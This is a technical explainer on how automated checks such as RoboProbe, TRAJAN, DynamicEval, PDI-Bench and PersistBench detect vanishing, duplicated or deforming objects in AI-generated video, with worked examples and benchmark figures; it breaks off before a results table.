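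A percentile rank describes a video's place in a group, so RoboProbe's score has no meaning for a single clip. It also changes with the group. The same clip of a vanishing cup might rank at 0.98 among videos from a generator that rarely loses objects and at 0.75 among videos from one that often loses them. Even in a group with no errors, some video still gets the top rank.

The score performed about as well when Yang and colleagues ranked each video only against held-out videos. They did this in three different ways, and the AUROC stayed between 0.956 and 0.959, compared with 0.957 originally. A user with one new clip could therefore store the raw scores of a reference collection and look up where the clip's score would rank among them.

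But the reference clips should resemble the new one. The held-out videos in these tests all came from the same collection of robot tasks. The 40-second café clip has many more frames than most of those videos, so there are more frames in which a detector could briefly mistake something for a second cup. Because the duplication rule keeps only the strongest case, a long clip ranked against short ones would tend to look worse than it is.

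### What the thresholds give up

Almost every constant in these rules suppresses some tracker mistakes but also hides some generator errors. Bridging one missed detection prevents a false flag when a hand briefly passes in front of the cup, but it also makes the check miss a cup that vanishes from a bare table for four frames, unless the detector runs twice in that time.

The vanishing rule requires five sightings over 12 frames. This filters out detections that flicker on and off, but it also means the rule misses a cup that vanishes after only eight frames. The rule ignores the last few frames, where a single missed detection would look like a disappearance, so it also misses a cup that really vanishes just before the end. To avoid flagging the waiter, it ignores disappearances at the edge of the picture, including those of cups that really vanish there.

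The pop-in conditions keep the check from treating a fragment of the original cup as a new one. A copy that slowly slides out of the original may fail these conditions because it starts too close, but the duplication rule can still catch it once the two masks separate. A second cup that appears for only five frames is too brief for the pop-in rule, but the duplication rule can catch it because the detector runs on at least one of any five consecutive frames.

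The linking cost gives appearance three times the weight of distance. This helps when an object moves fast, but it makes sudden jumps easy to miss. If the cup disappears from one end of the table and an identical cup appears at the other end three frames later, the similarity might be 0.95 and d might be 0.5. The linking cost is then 0.04 + 0.125, or about 0.16, and the track continues across the table. A different object in exactly the same place, with a similarity of 0.30, has a linking cost of 0.525.

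A different object can hide a disappearance. The check keeps the three most similar boxes in each frame, however poor the resemblance, so after a cup vanishes, one of them might be a red napkin. If the napkin's similarity is 0.30, it passes the minimum of 0.25. When no better match is available, the linker may continue the cup's track on the napkin, and the vanishing rule will not flag the missing cup.

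The duplication rule, as Yang and colleagues state it, doesn't account for how many matching objects the video started with, so a table laid with two matching cups meets its conditions from the first frame. The judge's instructions partly compensate by excluding objects that were there at the start.

Other checks compare the object count with that in the starting picture. Wang and colleagues match objects one to one, so a confirmed extra cup has no partner and counts against the frame just as a missing cup does.

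*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* describes a more cautious rule. It groups similar objects in the opening frames and searches for them again at intervals. It reports a new object only if at least two of the later searches find at least two more members in the group than it started with. If a group began with four or more members, the rule also allows one extra piece from the segmentation model. These conditions should remove many false alarms in scenes full of similar things, where a segmentation model can easily split one object in two. But the rule never reports one red cup becoming two, because the excess is only one.

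### Following one object or all of them

RoboProbe tracks only the object the robot handles, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation. Tracking one object suits robot videos, where one object usually matters most to the task. It also keeps the method simple, since every detection can be compared with a single reference picture. The tracking takes about 34 seconds per video on an NVIDIA L40S processor.

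False alarms are another reason to follow few objects. If each track has a 2% chance of a false event, a check that follows one object wrongly flags 2% of error-free videos. With 20 independent tracks, at least one false event occurs in 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of error-free videos.

Only the judge can flag a teapot that appears beside the cup. Tracking needs a reference picture of the target from the first frame. In four of Yang and colleagues' videos, the detector couldn't find the target in that frame, so there was no tracking score. In a long film, many important objects appear only after the first frame.

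In *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*, Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026) track every suitable object, including those that appear late. Their check, DynSC-Eval, records a sudden appearance when a track starts away from the edges of the picture and the start of the video, and the same region of the previous frame contains no compatible object. It applies the same rule in reverse to record sudden disappearances. Searching for a compatible object helps avoid false reports when the tracker merely gives an object a new identity number, because the object is still there in the neighbouring frame. The check also records an event when an object's appearance suddenly changes drastically.

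Zhang and colleagues report these events as absolute rates. The spike rate is the share of tracks with at least one event, and the event rate is the number of events per 100 seconds of track. Suppose one of four objects in a five-second clip vanishes halfway through. The four tracks last 17.5 seconds in total and contain one event, so the spike rate is 25% and the event rate is 100/17.5, or about 5.7. Both rates can be calculated without comparing the clip to other videos. However, each tracker mistake adds directly to the rate, whereas mistakes that affect all videos equally largely cancel out in a ranking.

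To test the measures, Zhang and colleagues made 30-second animations in which 20 geometric shapes entered one after another, and added errors to a chosen share of them. The errors included sudden appearances, sudden disappearances and shapes that turned into a star for eight frames. The spike rate followed the share of faulty shapes almost exactly (R² = 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit), while VBench's subject-consistency score barely changed. The shapes moved smoothly along two separate paths, so the test shows that the counting works when tracking is easy, but provides much less evidence that it works in scenes such as a crowded café.

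The two rates can rank generators differently. Zhang and colleagues tested three models that generate 60-second videos:

| Model | Tracks with an event | Events per 100 track-seconds | VBench subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive | 46.5% | 8.4 | 97.98 |
| Helios | 28.7% | 9.1 | 94.33 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 33.5% | 11.0 | 94.16 |

LongLive had the largest share of tracks with an event but the lowest event rate, probably because its tracks were longer, which left more time for something to go wrong. The event rate is the fairer comparison for videos of different lengths. An editor needs to know how many objects in the film require attention, and the spike rate is closer to that. LongLive had the highest VBench consistency score of any model tested, at any length, although nearly half of its tracks contained an event.

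## Using point tracks to find objects that change shape or dissolve

An object can keep an unbroken track from the first frame to the last and still change shape. Suppose the handle of the red cup melts into its side over two seconds. SAM 2's mask loses a few pixels in each frame but overlaps the previous mask almost completely, so the rules for vanished and duplicated objects don't flag it. The mask shows which pixels belong to the cup, but not which part of the cup each pixel shows. Point tracks do show that, and several checks use them to find objects that ripple, stretch or dissolve.

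### What a point tracker returns

A point tracker takes a video and a list of query points, each given as a frame number and a position. *Generative Point Tracking with Flow Matching* (2025) describes three outputs for each point in each frame: a position, a mark for whether the point is visible, and a confidence, which estimates how accurate the position is. One query on the cup's handle gives 600 positions and 600 visibility marks over the 25-second first shot of the café clip.

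As Jung, Zholus and colleagues explain in *TAPNext++* (2026), most trackers search the other frames for features that match the query point, then refine the resulting path in several passes. BootsTAPIR works this way and was trained partly on unlabelled real videos. CoTracker3 tracks all the query points together, so the movement of one point can help locate its neighbours.

TAPNext++ is a newer model that processes one frame at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Its predecessor, *TAPNext* (Zholus, Doersch and colleagues, 2025), was trained on sequences of only 48 frames. Jung and colleagues found that a version of it lost accuracy after about 150 frames even when every frame was the same image, so they trained the new model on sequences of up to 1,024 frames. On synthetic videos of 1,149 frames or more, TAPNext++ had a survival rate, which measures how long a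 tracker follows a point before losing it, of 67.9%, compared with 56.3% for CoTracker3. On robot videos averaging 272 frames, CoTracker3 was more accurate, so the better choice may depend on the length of the shot.

### From points to a shape

Suppose a tracker follows 50 points spread over a cup. The cup is rigid, so as the camera moves, the paths of a few points are enough to predict the rest. If the handle melts, the tracker has no correct place to put the points that were on it. It may mark them as hidden, let them slide onto the side of the cup, or move them to something similar elsewhere in the frame. In each case, they stop moving in step with the other points.

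The simplest check counts how many points can still be tracked. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), a study of generated robot videos, places a 16 × 16 grid of points on the first frame and treats a drop in that number as a sign of geometric instability. But points are also lost when a waiter steps in front of them or the camera turns away, so the count doesn't show whether a cup has dissolved or is just hidden. How the remaining points move is more informative.

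### How TRAJAN reconstructs motion

*Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAJAN, a model that evaluates motion by trying to reconstruct it. TRAJAN is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it from the compressed version. It was trained on 15 million clips of real video, each 150 frames long and without cuts. BootsTAPIR tracked 4,096 points in each clip, starting from random positions in random frames.

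The first half of the network turns each track into a list of 256 numbers, ignoring the frames in which the point is hidden. It then combines these lists into a summary of 8,192 numbers (128 lists of 64), however many tracks there are. A set of 4,096 tracks over 150 frames contains about 1.2 million coordinates, so the summary is too small to store every path. It has to rely on regularities, such as a whole region moving left at the same speed.

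The second half receives the summary and one query, made up of a position and a frame number. It predicts the full path of the point at that position in that frame, and whether the point is visible or hidden in each frame. The queries come from tracks that the first half never received, so the network has to infer each path from the motion around it.

This reconstruction works well for a real cup because its points move together. If the handle ripples or melts, its points move in ways that can't be predicted from the rest of the cup and that were rare or absent in the training videos, so the reconstructed paths don't match the tracked ones.

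### Scoring the reconstruction

The score is Average Jaccard, a standard measure of point tracking that covers both position and visibility. For a distance threshold δ, the Jaccard score is

Jaccard = TP/(TP + FP + FN).

A true positive (TP) is a predicted position within δ of the tracked one. A false positive (FP) is a prediction that is farther away than δ, or that marks a hidden point as visible. A false negative (FN) is a visible point whose prediction is too far away or marked hidden. A visible point predicted in the wrong place therefore counts as both a false positive and a false negative. Average Jaccard averages the scores at δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, with the picture rescaled to 256 × 256.

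Suppose BootsTAPIR finds a point on the handle visible in ten frames. TRAJAN marks it hidden in one of them and misses by 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 1.8, 3, 3.5, 6, 7 and 12 pixels in the others:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0.12 |
| 2 pixels | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.27 |
| 4 pixels | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 8 pixels | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 16 pixels | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

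The average score is 0.49, which would not be alarming by itself because TRAJAN averages only 0.558 on real videos it has not trained on. The score compares TRAJAN's estimate of each path with BootsTAPIR's, which is treated as correct, so it can also fall when BootsTAPIR makes a mistake tracking an intact cup.

Allen and colleagues locate errors by scoring each point over a short window of frames. In one of their examples, a glove changes shape early in a video and then settles. The score drops sharply while the glove is changing, mostly because of the points on and around it. A check could average the scores of the points inside each object's mask and produce a flag such as "red cup, frames 310 to 360, surface motion inconsistent".

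TRAJAN processes at most 150 frames at a time, so the café clip would need several windows, four for the first shot alone. If the handle took 20 seconds to melt, it would melt only a little in each window, and the score might barely change.

### How the score compares with people's ratings

Allen and colleagues first tested whether the score responds to changes of shape over time. They warped real videos by applying either the same distortion to every frame or a new one to each frame, which makes everything wobble. Scores based on appearance differed little between the two kinds of warping, while TRAJAN and warp error differed strongly. Warp error is a simpler measure that uses estimated pixel motion to predict one frame from another and calculates the prediction's error.

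They then collected ratings for two sets of generated videos. One contained 1,144 videos from 11 generators in the EvalCrafter collection, and the other came from VideoPhy and showed solid objects interacting. Three people from a pool of ten rated each video with sliders. The Spearman correlations with their ratings were:

| What people rated | EvalCrafter, TRAJAN | EvalCrafter, warp error | VideoPhy, TRAJAN | VideoPhy, warp error |
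|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion consistency | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Appearance consistency | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Realism | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Realism of interactions | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

For the two kinds of consistency, TRAJAN's correlations range from 0.25 to 0.32. If the scores and ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means the check orders about 60% of random pairs of videos the same way the raters do, compared with 50% for guessing. The raters also disagreed with one another. Their ratings of a single video typically had a standard deviation of 0.46 to 0.49, nearly half that of one person's ratings across all the videos.

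TRAJAN's correlations with consistency rose to between 0.33 and 0.51 on videos with moderate or fast camera motion. But it did not always beat warp error, which did slightly better on both kinds of consistency when five people per question rated EvalCrafter videos on a five-point scale.

However, much of warp error's correlation with human ratings may come from differences in how much motion the videos contain. In EvalCrafter's original ratings, people gave lower consistency scores to videos with more motion, and warp error had a correlation of 0.61 with those scores, compared with 0.52 for TRAJAN. When Allen and colleagues compared only videos with similar, substantial amounts of motion, TRAJAN's correlation fell to 0.33 and warp error's fell to 0.08.

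### Why ranking generators is easier

TRAJAN's average scores ranked the 11 EvalCrafter generators in nearly the same order as people's average realism ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9. A score based on VideoMAE, a general video model, reached only 0.07.

The improvement over single videos comes largely from averaging. Suppose generator A's clips score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than generator B's, with the standard deviation measured across clips from one generator. If we compare one random clip from each, A scores higher only 58% of the time. If we compare averages over 104 clips each, the number in this study, A scores higher 98% of the time. Averaging also makes the human ratings steadier.

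Averaging can't remove a bias that affects all of a generator's clips, such as a tendency toward slow, easily tracked motion. It also doesn't help an editor who has one café clip and wants to know whether the cup in it changes shape or dissolves. The correlations near 0.3 are the ones that apply to a single clip.

### The glass that sank into the table

One video in the study shows a beer glass that disappears by collapsing into the table. People rated it poorly for consistency and realism, but it scored well on every automated measure. The glass moves smoothly and is easy to track, so TRAJAN can reconstruct its path. The video is wrong because nothing in the scene would cause a glass to collapse.

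A rule about track endings might catch this error, because the glass's mask shrinks to nothing in the middle of the picture. TRAJAN is poorly suited to sudden disappearances. Allen and colleagues designed its summary to be largely unaffected by hidden points, because two objects can move alike even if one is partly covered. A cup that vanishes between two frames is treated as a group of hidden points, much as it would be if an arm had covered it.

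Point-track scores sometimes disagree with human ratings for reasons that have little to do with shape. Raters gave low consistency scores to a video of dogs playing poker, apparently because of its subject, even though the dogs moved plausibly and kept their appearance.

### DynamicEval and the distance between neighbours

*DynamicEval* (Babu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2025) uses points without training a new model. A language model extracts the names of the moving objects from the prompt, GroundingDINO finds those objects, and SAM 2 tracks their masks through the video. CoTracker then follows random points inside each mask. In each frame, the check measures the distance from each point to its nearest neighbours.

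If d(t) is the distance between two neighbouring points in frame t, and m(t) is its moving average over nearby frames, the pair's error over T frames is

δ = (1/T) × Σₜ |d(t) − m(t)|.

The check averages this error over all the pairs on an object, then over all the objects. The distances between points don't change when the whole cup slides across the picture. They grow as the camera approaches, but usually smoothly, so the moving average follows most of the growth.

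For example, suppose the distance from the cup's rim to its handle is 20, 20, 26, 20 and 20 pixels in five frames. With a three-frame moving average, the three middle frames all average 22, and the deviations are 2, 4 and 2 pixels. If the distance is instead 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 pixels, the moving average equals the distance in each middle frame and the deviation is zero. The handle has moved 40% farther from the rim, but the check gives the same result as it would for a camera moving closer. Babu and colleagues report a related failure, in which people rejected unnatural objects that stayed rigid and moved smoothly.

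The test of the check used 100 prompts that called for camera movement, and ten generators made three videos from each. People compared 7,500 pairs of videos on two questions, the consistency of the background and the consistency of the foreground objects. Each question got three answers per pair, for a total of 45,000 annotations.

For foreground objects, a combined score that averages the point check with VBench's subject-consistency score matched people's choice of video 58.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for VBench's score alone. Where all three annotators agreed, the combined score matched their choice 62.7% of the time and VBench's 58.8%. In picking people's favourite among ten videos, the combined score succeeded 19.7% of the time and VBench's 16.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. These results don't show how well the point check performs alone.

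As with TRAJAN, agreement was much closer for whole generators. Across the ten, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.772 for the new check and 0.334 for VBench. The new check's lead was much smaller on single pairs of clips from different generators, where it scored 56.5% and VBench scored 54.3%. Both did better on pairs from the same generator (60.7% and 59.1%), probably because such videos are more alike in content.

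The check takes about 2.2 minutes per video on an NVIDIA A100 processor, or one minute with lighter models. Generating a video with Wan2.1 on the same processor took 50 minutes, so a studio could check every take without adding much time.

### PDI-Bench and rigidity in three dimensions

*Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) presents PDI-Bench, which measures distances in an estimated 3D scene instead of the flat picture. It uses MegaSaM, a reconstruction model, to assign a 3D position to every pixel, and CoTracker3 to follow points on the object. Together, these give the 3D position of each tracked point in each frame. If the object is rigid, the distance between any two points should stay constant across frames.

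In each later frame, the method divides the distance between each pair of points by their distance in the first frame. It then takes the median of these ratios, finds how far each ratio is from that median, and divides the median of those differences by the median ratio. The rigidity score is the average of this value over the later frames, so a lower score means a more rigid object.

If three pairs on the cup have ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, the median is 1.0, the differences from it are 0.2, 0 and 0.3, and the frame scores 0.2. If all three ratios are 1.3, the frame scores 0. This protects the rigidity score from errors in the estimated scale of the whole scene, but it also lets a cup swell evenly by 30% without changing the score. A separate measure detects such swelling by checking whether the object's height in pixels multiplied by its depth stays constant. A cup that is 100 pixels tall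 at two metres should be 50 pixels tall at four.

The method compares every distance with the first frame, so a slowly stretching handle raises the rigidity score even when DynamicEval's deviation stays at zero. However, it can miss an object that dissolves completely, because it discards points that jump too far or lose visibility, and these may be the ones on the dissolving part. When too few pairs of points remain visible, the method reuses the previous frame's score. If no form of the measurement is possible, the score is 0, the same as for a perfectly rigid object.

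Wu and colleagues applied the method to 15 real clips and 168 generated ones. Real video had an average rigidity score of 0.118, and the six generators' averages ranged from 0.207 to 0.515. Scores varied greatly with the kind of motion. Real objects moving in a straight line scored 0.037, while real objects on curved paths scored 0.275, slightly worse than two of the generators on such paths. Each of these averages covers only a few real clips, but a cut-off set on straight-line motion would probably flag many real cars going round a bend.

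Seven computer vision experts rated clips for physical realism, and their ranking of six generators exactly matched the ranking by PDI-Bench's overall score. Rigidity has a weight of only 0.2 in that score, and scale and smoothness of movement make up the rest. The ranking by rigidity alone has a Spearman correlation of −0.2 with the experts' ranking. HunyuanVideo, which the experts ranked last, has the second-best rigidity score. Six generators are too few to show that rigidity is a poor measure, but the overall score's match with the experts does not support using rigidity alone.

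### Deformations that people miss

Viewers' ratings are unreliable for very small changes in shape. In *NRG-Twins*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed seven people two copies of a real clip, one with a slightly deformed region. At each deformation size tested, people picked out the deformation in only 2 to 16 of 42 judgments. An automated check that flags a slight ripple may therefore be right even if viewers don't see it.

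Fan and colleagues labeled deformation without relying on viewers' judgments. They had a generator re-create real clips of static scenes from a few frames of each, then measured how far each part of the new video was from where it would be if the scene were rigid. Seven existing methods distinguished clearly deformed pixels from intact ones with AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.74, while a detector trained on the new labels reached 0.85. These seven methods did not include TRAJAN or DynamicEval's check, and most were designed to find moving objects in real video.

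The deformation check *GeCo* (2025) did well on real clips with artificial warps, where motion was the best cue for locating the warped region. Its AUROC was 0.585 on a video generator's own errors. Testing on artificial warps can therefore overstate how well a deformation check works on generated video.

### Choosing between the checks

The beer glass is an observed failure of TRAJAN. The other entries in this table are expectations that follow from how each score works:

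| What happens to the cup | TRAJAN | DynamicEval's check | PDI-Bench's rigidity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its surface ripples from frame to frame | Likely to flag | Likely to flag | Likely to flag |
| Its handle stretches steadily for several seconds | Uncertain | Unlikely to flag | Likely to flag |
| It swells evenly | Uncertain | Unlikely to flag | Unlikely to flag |
| It sinks smoothly into the table | Unlikely to flag | Unlikely to flag | Likely to flag while enough points remain |
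| It vanishes between two frames | Unlikely to flag | Uncertain | Unlikely to flag |

Comparing later frames with the first is the most direct way to test for slow deformation in cups, cars and furniture. It works less well for people, because the distance between a person's hand and shoulder changes whenever they bend their arm. TRAJAN, which has learned from real human movement, can allow for this, and DynamicEval's check tolerates any bending that is smooth enough.

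*Generative Action Tell-Tales* (Thomas, Lim and colleagues, 2025) instead checks people by fitting a 3D body model to each frame, which separates pose from build. A woman's pose should change as she sits down, but her build should not, so a sudden change of build suggests that the generator has altered her body. Because the body model was trained only on real people, it may fit a normal arm to one that is much too long. The method therefore also uses the positions of the joints in the picture, which don't have this bias.

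None of the three point-based checks directly compares an object's appearance from frame to frame. If the woman's face gradually becomes someone else's while her eyes, nose and mouth stay in place, a tracker may follow the corner of an eye from one face to the other. The distances between the points may hardly change, and all three scores could remain good.

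## Objects that are hidden or leave the picture

When an object's track ends, the object may have vanished, gone behind something or left the frame. Only vanishing is an error, but all three can produce the same track. A check with no record of what the video should show must use the rest of the picture to judge whether the object was hidden or left the frame.

In Yang and colleagues' videos, the robot's hand often hid part of the object it was handling. They measured this in 802 of the videos. The hand covered at least 20% of the object's outline at some point in 55.1% of them, and at least half of it in 30.0%.

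### Tests for an excused absence

The simplest way to tell whether a missing object has left the picture is to check whether it was last seen at the edge. The edge of its bounding box is a better guide than the centre, because a waiter who fills a fifth of the picture's width touches the side while his centre is still 10% of the width away. If neither a cup on a table nor the camera is moving, the cup can't have left the picture, however close to the edge it was. If the camera turns away, that explains the cup's absence only while the camera points elsewhere, and the cup should still be on the table when the camera turns back.

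For occlusion, a check can measure whether another object's mask has taken the missing object's place. RoboProbe does this for the robot's hand:

hidden share = |(E \ Oₜ) ∩ Gₜ| / |E|

E is the expected silhouette, the object's mask from the most recent frame clear of the hand, shifted to where the object should be in frame t. Oₜ and Gₜ are the masks of the object and the hand in frame t, and vertical bars denote the number of pixels. E \ Oₜ is the part of the silhouette missing from the object's mask. The hidden share is the fraction of the silhouette that is both missing from that mask and covered by the hand.

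RoboProbe counts a frame as occluded if the hidden share is at least 0.2, the hand covers at least 60% of the missing pixels, and at least 20% of the object's tracked points lie under the hand. All three conditions must hold for at least two frames in a row. The table applies the first two to a cup with an expected silhouette of 1,000 pixels:

| What happened | Missing pixels | Missing pixels under the hand | Hidden share | Hand's part of the missing pixels | Result |
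|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand moved in front of the cup | 600 | 540 | 0.54 | 90% | Occluded |
| The cup vanished with the hand partly in front of it | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 30% | Not occluded |
| The cup vanished from in front of the hand | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | Occluded, wrongly |

The second row shows why the hidden share isn't enough by itself. The hand covers 30% of the silhouette, but the other 70% is missing too. In the third row, the cup was between the camera and the hand. When the cup vanishes, the hand behind it becomes visible and its mask grows to fill the gap. The condition on tracked points may not help, because a point tracker could well leave the points where the cup was.

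Yang and colleagues use this test to choose frames for their object-deformation check, but not in their vanishing rule. Adding the test to a vanishing rule for the café clip would require masks for everything that could hide the cup, including the pillar and the furniture. The test also depends on shifting the silhouette to the right place, which is difficult if the cup moves while hidden.

Depth can settle the third case. If the cup was two metres from the camera and the hand now in its place is at 1.6 metres, the hand could be hiding it. If the hand is at 2.3 metres, the camera can see past the place where the cup should be, so the cup is gone. Glass is an exception because an object behind it should stay visible. RoboProbe's check for objects that pass through solid surfaces therefore uses a separate model to find transparent surfaces, and compares depths there instead of relying on what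 is hidden.

Estimated depth is noisy, especially at object edges. Yang and colleagues reduced the noise by reconstructing a close crop instead of the full frame. In seven test videos, this lowered the median frame-to-frame jitter of the static scene from 0.47% to 0.35% of the camera distance, or about 7 millimetres at two metres. It also cut the share of smeared points at the object's edge from 13% to 7%. Depth this precise can separate a cup from a waiter standing behind it, but perhaps not from the fingers holding it.

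A check should test whether a hidden object reappears once nothing is blocking it. For example, when a waiter's arm covers a cup on a table, the check can mark the cup as hidden and compare the arm with the cup's expected silhouette in each frame. When the two no longer overlap, it can search for the cup. If the cup is not on the table, the arm no longer explains its absence. The waiter may have picked it up, so the check should also search near his hand. If the shot ends before the arm moves away, the check should report "unknown".

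This test can catch a cup that goes behind an arm and never reappears, which the other tests would not count as an error. But it only works if the tracker can find the cup again. If the tracker fails, the test can't distinguish a cup that is back in plain view from one that never returned.

### How well trackers find an object again

Segmentation trackers are most accurate when the object stays in view. Ravi and colleagues report a J&F of 90.7 for the large version of SAM 2 on DAVIS 2017, a benchmark of short clips. The same model scores 78.0 on LVOS, which has much longer videos, and 78.4 on the SA-V test set. Even SAM 3 reaches only 60.3 on MOSEv2.

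Target absence explains only part of the difference in SAM 2.1's scores between benchmarks. *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3* (Hong, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the target is visible in an average of 99% of frames in DAVIS 2017, 75% in SA-V and 76% in MOSEv2. Yet SAM 2.1's scores on SA-V and MOSEv2 differ by about 30 points. MOSEv2 also has crowds, tiny or camouflaged objects, darkness and bad weather.

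MOSEv2 gives separate scores for disappearance and reappearance. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOS-Agent*, the winning entry to an August 2026 contest on this benchmark, the results were:

| Method | Overall | Disappearance | Reappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 alone | 62.5 | 78.9 | 25.3 |
| Third place | 64.4 | 80.3 | 27.5 |
| Second place | 66.2 | 81.6 | 26.9 |
| VOS-Agent (first place) | 69.8 | 79.1 | 34.9 |

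All four are far better at handling an object's disappearance than its return. The second-place entry, *Competitive Memory Readout for Robust Video Object Segmentation* (2026), is a version of SAM 3 that compares the target with similar objects nearby. It had the best disappearance score of the four, but its reappearance score was only 1.6 points above that of SAM 3 alone. Earlier methods also scored low on reappearance. *MOSEv2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports reappearance scores from 7.8 to 34.9 for the methods tested on the validation set.

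VOS-Agent's gains suggest that trackers need help recognizing distinctive objects and following tiny ones. For objects that people would recognize by a logo, printed text or unusual clothing, a vision-language model writes a description. If its own search and SAM 3 find different candidates, the model compares both with the original object. This raised the reappearance score from 25.3 to 31.2, and adding a separate tracker for tiny objects raised it to 34.9. Neither addition changed the disappearance score by more than 0.2 points.

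*Re-Prompting SAM 3 via Object Retrieval* (2026) searches later frames for the lost object and prompts SAM 3 again when it finds a match. In generated video, this carries the same risk as SAM 3's own refresh, because the match may be a similar cup that the generator has substituted for the original.

Longer absences may be harder for trackers, although the evidence is thin. *Learning to Reason with Persistent Object States for Video Instance Segmentation* (2026) groups reappearances in the LVOS benchmark by how long the object was gone. In the first version of LVOS, the base tracker's average mask IoU after the object returned was 70.6 for gaps of 5 to 10 frames, 51.1 for 11 to 30, 72.2 for 31 to 100 and 23.6 for longer ones. The second version shows the same pattern. The rise for gaps of 31 to 100 frames shows that length isn't the only factor, and the lowest figures in the two versions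 come from only six and nine events.

### Why a good tracking score can mislead

J&F has a quirk that matters for permanence checks. In a frame where the object is absent, an empty mask scores 1, and a mask of even one pixel scores 0. Hong and colleagues show that the expected score is therefore

J&F = τ·p₁·s + (1 − τ)·p₀,

where τ is the share of frames in which the object is visible, p₁ is the share of those frames in which the tracker outputs a mask, and s is the average quality of these masks. The last term, p₀, is the share of frames without the object that the tracker correctly leaves empty.

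A program that never outputs a mask has a p₀ of 1 and a p₁ of 0, so it scores 1 − τ. To show this, Hong and colleagues built FaVOS, a benchmark of 200 videos. In one half of the benchmark, the target is visible in about 20% of frames. This program scores 80.0 on that half, while SAM 3 scores 78.7 (0.20 × 0.89 × 0.84 + 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.79). Hong and colleagues propose a version of J&F that compares the masks over the whole video at once, which gives the program 0 and SAM 3 56.0.

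For a permanence check, p₀ and p₁ are more useful than either total. A tracker with a low p₀ keeps drawing masks after the object has gone, so the check misses disappearances. A tracker with a low p₁ loses objects that are still there, which causes false alarms.

| Tracker | Absent frames left empty (target visible 20% / 40% of the time) | Visible frames with a mask (20% / 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | 76% / 90% | 81% / 83% |
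| SAMURAI | 58% / 68% | 91% / 93% |
| SAM2Long | 76% / 83% | 84% / 87% |
| SAM 3 | 80% / 88% | 89% / 90% |

SAMURAI rarely loses an object that is present, but in the harder half of FaVOS, it outputs a mask in 42% of the frames where the target is absent. It would be a poor choice for detecting that a cup has vanished, even though it beats SAM 2.1 on several standard benchmarks. SAM 3 has the best balance of the four, but it still outputs a mask in 12% to 20% of frames where the target is absent and no mask in 10% to 11% of frames where it is visible.

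These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary clips, because Hong and colleagues chose targets that disappear and reappear and left out easy cases. The rates are also percentages of frames, so one long failure and many brief ones can give the same figure, but a rule that bridges short gaps would remove only the brief ones.

### Using 360-degree video to show what is out of view

Nobody can check from an ordinary video what happened to an object after it left the picture. PersistBench, which He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma present in *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?*, solves this with 360-degree video. Such a video records every direction at once, so they can cut two ordinary videos from the same recording. One is the input video, in which the camera turns away from an object, such as a motorcycle, and the other is a reference video that keeps the object in view throughout.

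The model under test receives the input video and the camera path of the reference video, and has to generate what the reference camera would show. Because the camera path is given, a different choice of view can't justify leaving out the motorcycle. The reference video shows that the motorcycle should be there, and where.

The benchmark has 2,000 such pairs, half with static objects and half with moving ones, selected from 24,000 clips. The object is typically visible in the input for about 2.6 seconds and out of view for about as long. SAM 3 finds and tracks the objects in the original recording. When a 360-degree video is stored as a flat picture, its left and right edges show adjacent parts of the scene. An object that crosses one edge reappears at the other, and SAM 3 often gives it a new identity. Placing a second copy of the picture beside the first lets SAM 3 track the object across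 the edge without interruption.

PersistBench tests objects that leave the picture, but not objects hidden behind something else. The reference camera cannot show what is behind a pillar, so the benchmark needs objects that nothing else blocks from view.

### How PersistBench scores permanence

The permanence score is the share of frames that pass both of the tests described earlier, one by SAM 2 and one by a vision-language model judge:

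Perm = (1/T) × Σₜ 1[SAMₜ and VLMₜ]

T is the number of frames, counting from the first in which the input shows the object. The bracket equals 1 if SAM 2 has a mask in frame t and the judge recognizes the object there, and 0 otherwise. If SAM 2 keeps a mask in 90 of 100 frames and the judge recognizes the object in 80 of those, the score is 80%.

SAM 2 needs a starting mask, but the generated video doesn't come with one. The check uses DINOv3, an embedding model, to find the region of the matching generated frame that is most similar to the object in the reference video. It then fits the real object's outline to that region to make the mask, and SAM 2 tracks it through the following frames.

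The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, compares a crop of the generated object with a crop of the real one from the same moment. Its instructions allow changes in pose, lighting, colour and texture, as long as the object is recognizable as the same kind of thing. The judge first examines up to 16 frames. If it gives the same answer for two neighbouring frames in this sample, the check assigns that answer to all the frames between them. If the answers differ, the judge examines more frames until it finds where the change happened. This saves many calls to the judge, but it can miss a brief disappearance between two sampled frames. SAM 2 may still detect the disappearance because it processes every frame.

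The judge also has instructions to ignore position, which helps explain why it accepted neighbouring trees in the earlier example. SAM 2 catches that kind of mistake, and the judge rejects the blobs that SAM 2 keeps tracking.

Two further scores measure position and appearance, using only frames in which SAM 2 has a mask. The position score for a frame is exp(−d/√A), where d is the distance between the centres of the generated and real objects and A is the real object's average area. For an object of 2,500 pixels, √A is 50, so an error of 25 pixels gives exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The appearance score is the average cosine similarity of the two objects' DINOv2 embeddings.

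### Results for objects in and out of view

He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma tested 12 models that reconstruct or generate moving scenes from a chosen camera position. These are the permanence scores of six of them. "In view" refers to the part of the clip in which the input video showed the object:

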